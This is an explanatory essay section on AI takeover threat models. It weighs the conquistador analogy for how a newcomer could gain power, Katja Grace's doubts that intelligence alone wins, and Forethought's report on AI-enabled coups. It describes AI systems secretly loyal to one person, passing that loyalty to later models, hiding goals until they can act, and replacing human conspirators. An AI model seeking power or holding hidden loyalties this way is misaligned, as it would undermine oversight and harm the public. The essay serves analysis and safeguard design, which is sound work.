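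Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. Steel armour and horses made a great difference in battle, but the Aztecs could still kill armoured men. He credits much of the conquerors' success to their skill at strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, while the Inca emperor had never faced anything similar. An AI might lack experience of conquest, but greater intelligence could make up for that.

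Cortés had many more fighters than his 500 Spanish soldiers, however. Local allies made up about 98% of his army. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The war was largely between Mexican peoples, and the Spanish ended up in power. This makes the case more relevant to AI in one way, because it suggests that a clever newcomer without an army can use other people's. A contest between people with AI advisers and people without them might end with the advisers in charge of both. The Tlaxcalans got privileges for their help but became subjects of the Spanish crown, which is roughly what Ruthenis expects to happen to people who make deals with a superintelligence.

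Critics of the analogy think disease explains more than cunning does. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, and an epidemic had probably helped start the civil war that divided the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, an attacker outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. But strength doesn't fall in proportion to population. A state that loses its ruler, its generals and the people who bring in the harvest may be unable to field an army.

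Kokotajlo has two better replies. Disease didn't help Albuquerque, because his opponents had lived with the same illnesses as the Portuguese. And in Mexico, the epidemics that killed the most people came decades after the conquest. After reading several histories, he still thought disease wasn't the main explanation.

The sample is also less impressive when it includes the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived to reach Mexico. Cortés himself lost hundreds of soldiers when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520. Accounts of his brilliance come largely from the Spanish, who had reasons to embellish them. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented a project of exploitation as a just war and portrayed the local people as childlike.

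Japan had much more warning than the Incas. When it faced far stronger Western navies in the 1850s, it had already heard how Britain had defeated China, and it had time to buy and copy Western weapons. Within about fifty years it defeated Russia in a major war. The conquests show that an attacker doesn't have to be more powerful than everyone else combined, but each depended on opponents who were divided or unprepared. A society that watches AI develop for years has a better chance of avoiding both.

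### What intelligence doesn't buy

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, doubts that greater intelligence tends to win. She notes that elephants don't rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. By the estimates she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI may have none of them.

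She also thinks people confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann wouldn't build better weapons than a hundred thousand people. It would do better to sell its work and buy what others have made, so its discoveries would go to its customers and its wages to its owner.

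A reader replied that studies of income are weak evidence about people with IQs far above 130, and that in business or war a small advantage may be enough to win. A more serious problem is that none of the clever people or groups in Grace's examples could copy themselves. Mensa would be much more important if each member could become a million people who worked all night and always agreed on the plan. Grace accepts this in part. She says that AIs that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Her objection therefore applies best to the early part of a slow takeoff.

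Events in 2026 support her view that permission matters, since officials decided who could use AI models that they could never have built themselves. Besides holding back GPT-5.6, the US government issued an export-control directive that, according to Anthropic, suspended all access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

But Grace also imagined a world where people distrust AIs and give them little weight in decisions. Four years later, organisations that run power, water and hospital systems were applying to have an AI search their software for flaws. They had good reasons, and people checked much of the AI's work. Still, an AI that is useful enough doesn't have to seize access to important systems, because the owners will offer it access.

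### When the small group is already in charge

The people who control an AI may have permission that the AI itself lacks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden et al., 2025) examines how heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies could use advanced AI to take over a country. They wouldn't need to be stronger than all of society, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

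Until now, even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or warn somebody. If a plot needs n people and each independently has a chance q of exposing it, it stays secret with probability

(1 − q)^n

If each person involved has a 2% chance of exposing a plot, a plot of 100 people stays secret about 13% of the time, and a plot of five about 90% of the time. Replacing the other 95 people with obedient AI systems removes most of the risk of exposure, along with the people who might have talked the plotters out of it.

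Forethought describes three ways AI raises the risk. An organisation's AI workforce might openly put its leader's orders above the law, for example if a president insists that military robots follow the commander-in-chief. An AI might also be secretly loyal to someone, such as the head of the company that built it, and pass this loyalty on to later models it helps create. Researchers have already trained simple models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though for now such deception is easy to discover. Finally, only a few people might have access to the best AI for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research.

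Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse, because auditors with weaker AI may be unable to detect a stronger AI's hidden loyalty. It could also give a few people an enormous workforce. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one project in 2030 could run 1 to 10 billion copies, which would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people because they never stop. Nobody has reached that efficiency, but even a thousandth of that workforce would be larger than any government could secretly employ.

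This threat exists whether or not developers solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. If they succeed, the AI may faithfully serve the person who orders the coup. If they fail without noticing, the coup might succeed at first, until the AI takes power from the person it was supposed to serve.

Forethought's reasoning about access is close to Buterin's. If everybody had equally good AI, a small group would find it hard to take over, because the others could keep it in check. The report therefore recommends that companies share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties and let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

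Demski's objection applies to these suppliers too, since their systems may share a flaw if the companies train them in similar ways. Forethought also admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they are worth having, partly because some leaders would never consider a coup unless an easy opportunity arose.

The safeguards can conflict with other kinds of safety. Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. The least restricted level is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic and the US government decide together who gets it. This is a sensible way to keep the models from criminals and hostile states, but Forethought considers leaders of AI companies and heads of state to be among the people most likely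 to attempt a coup.
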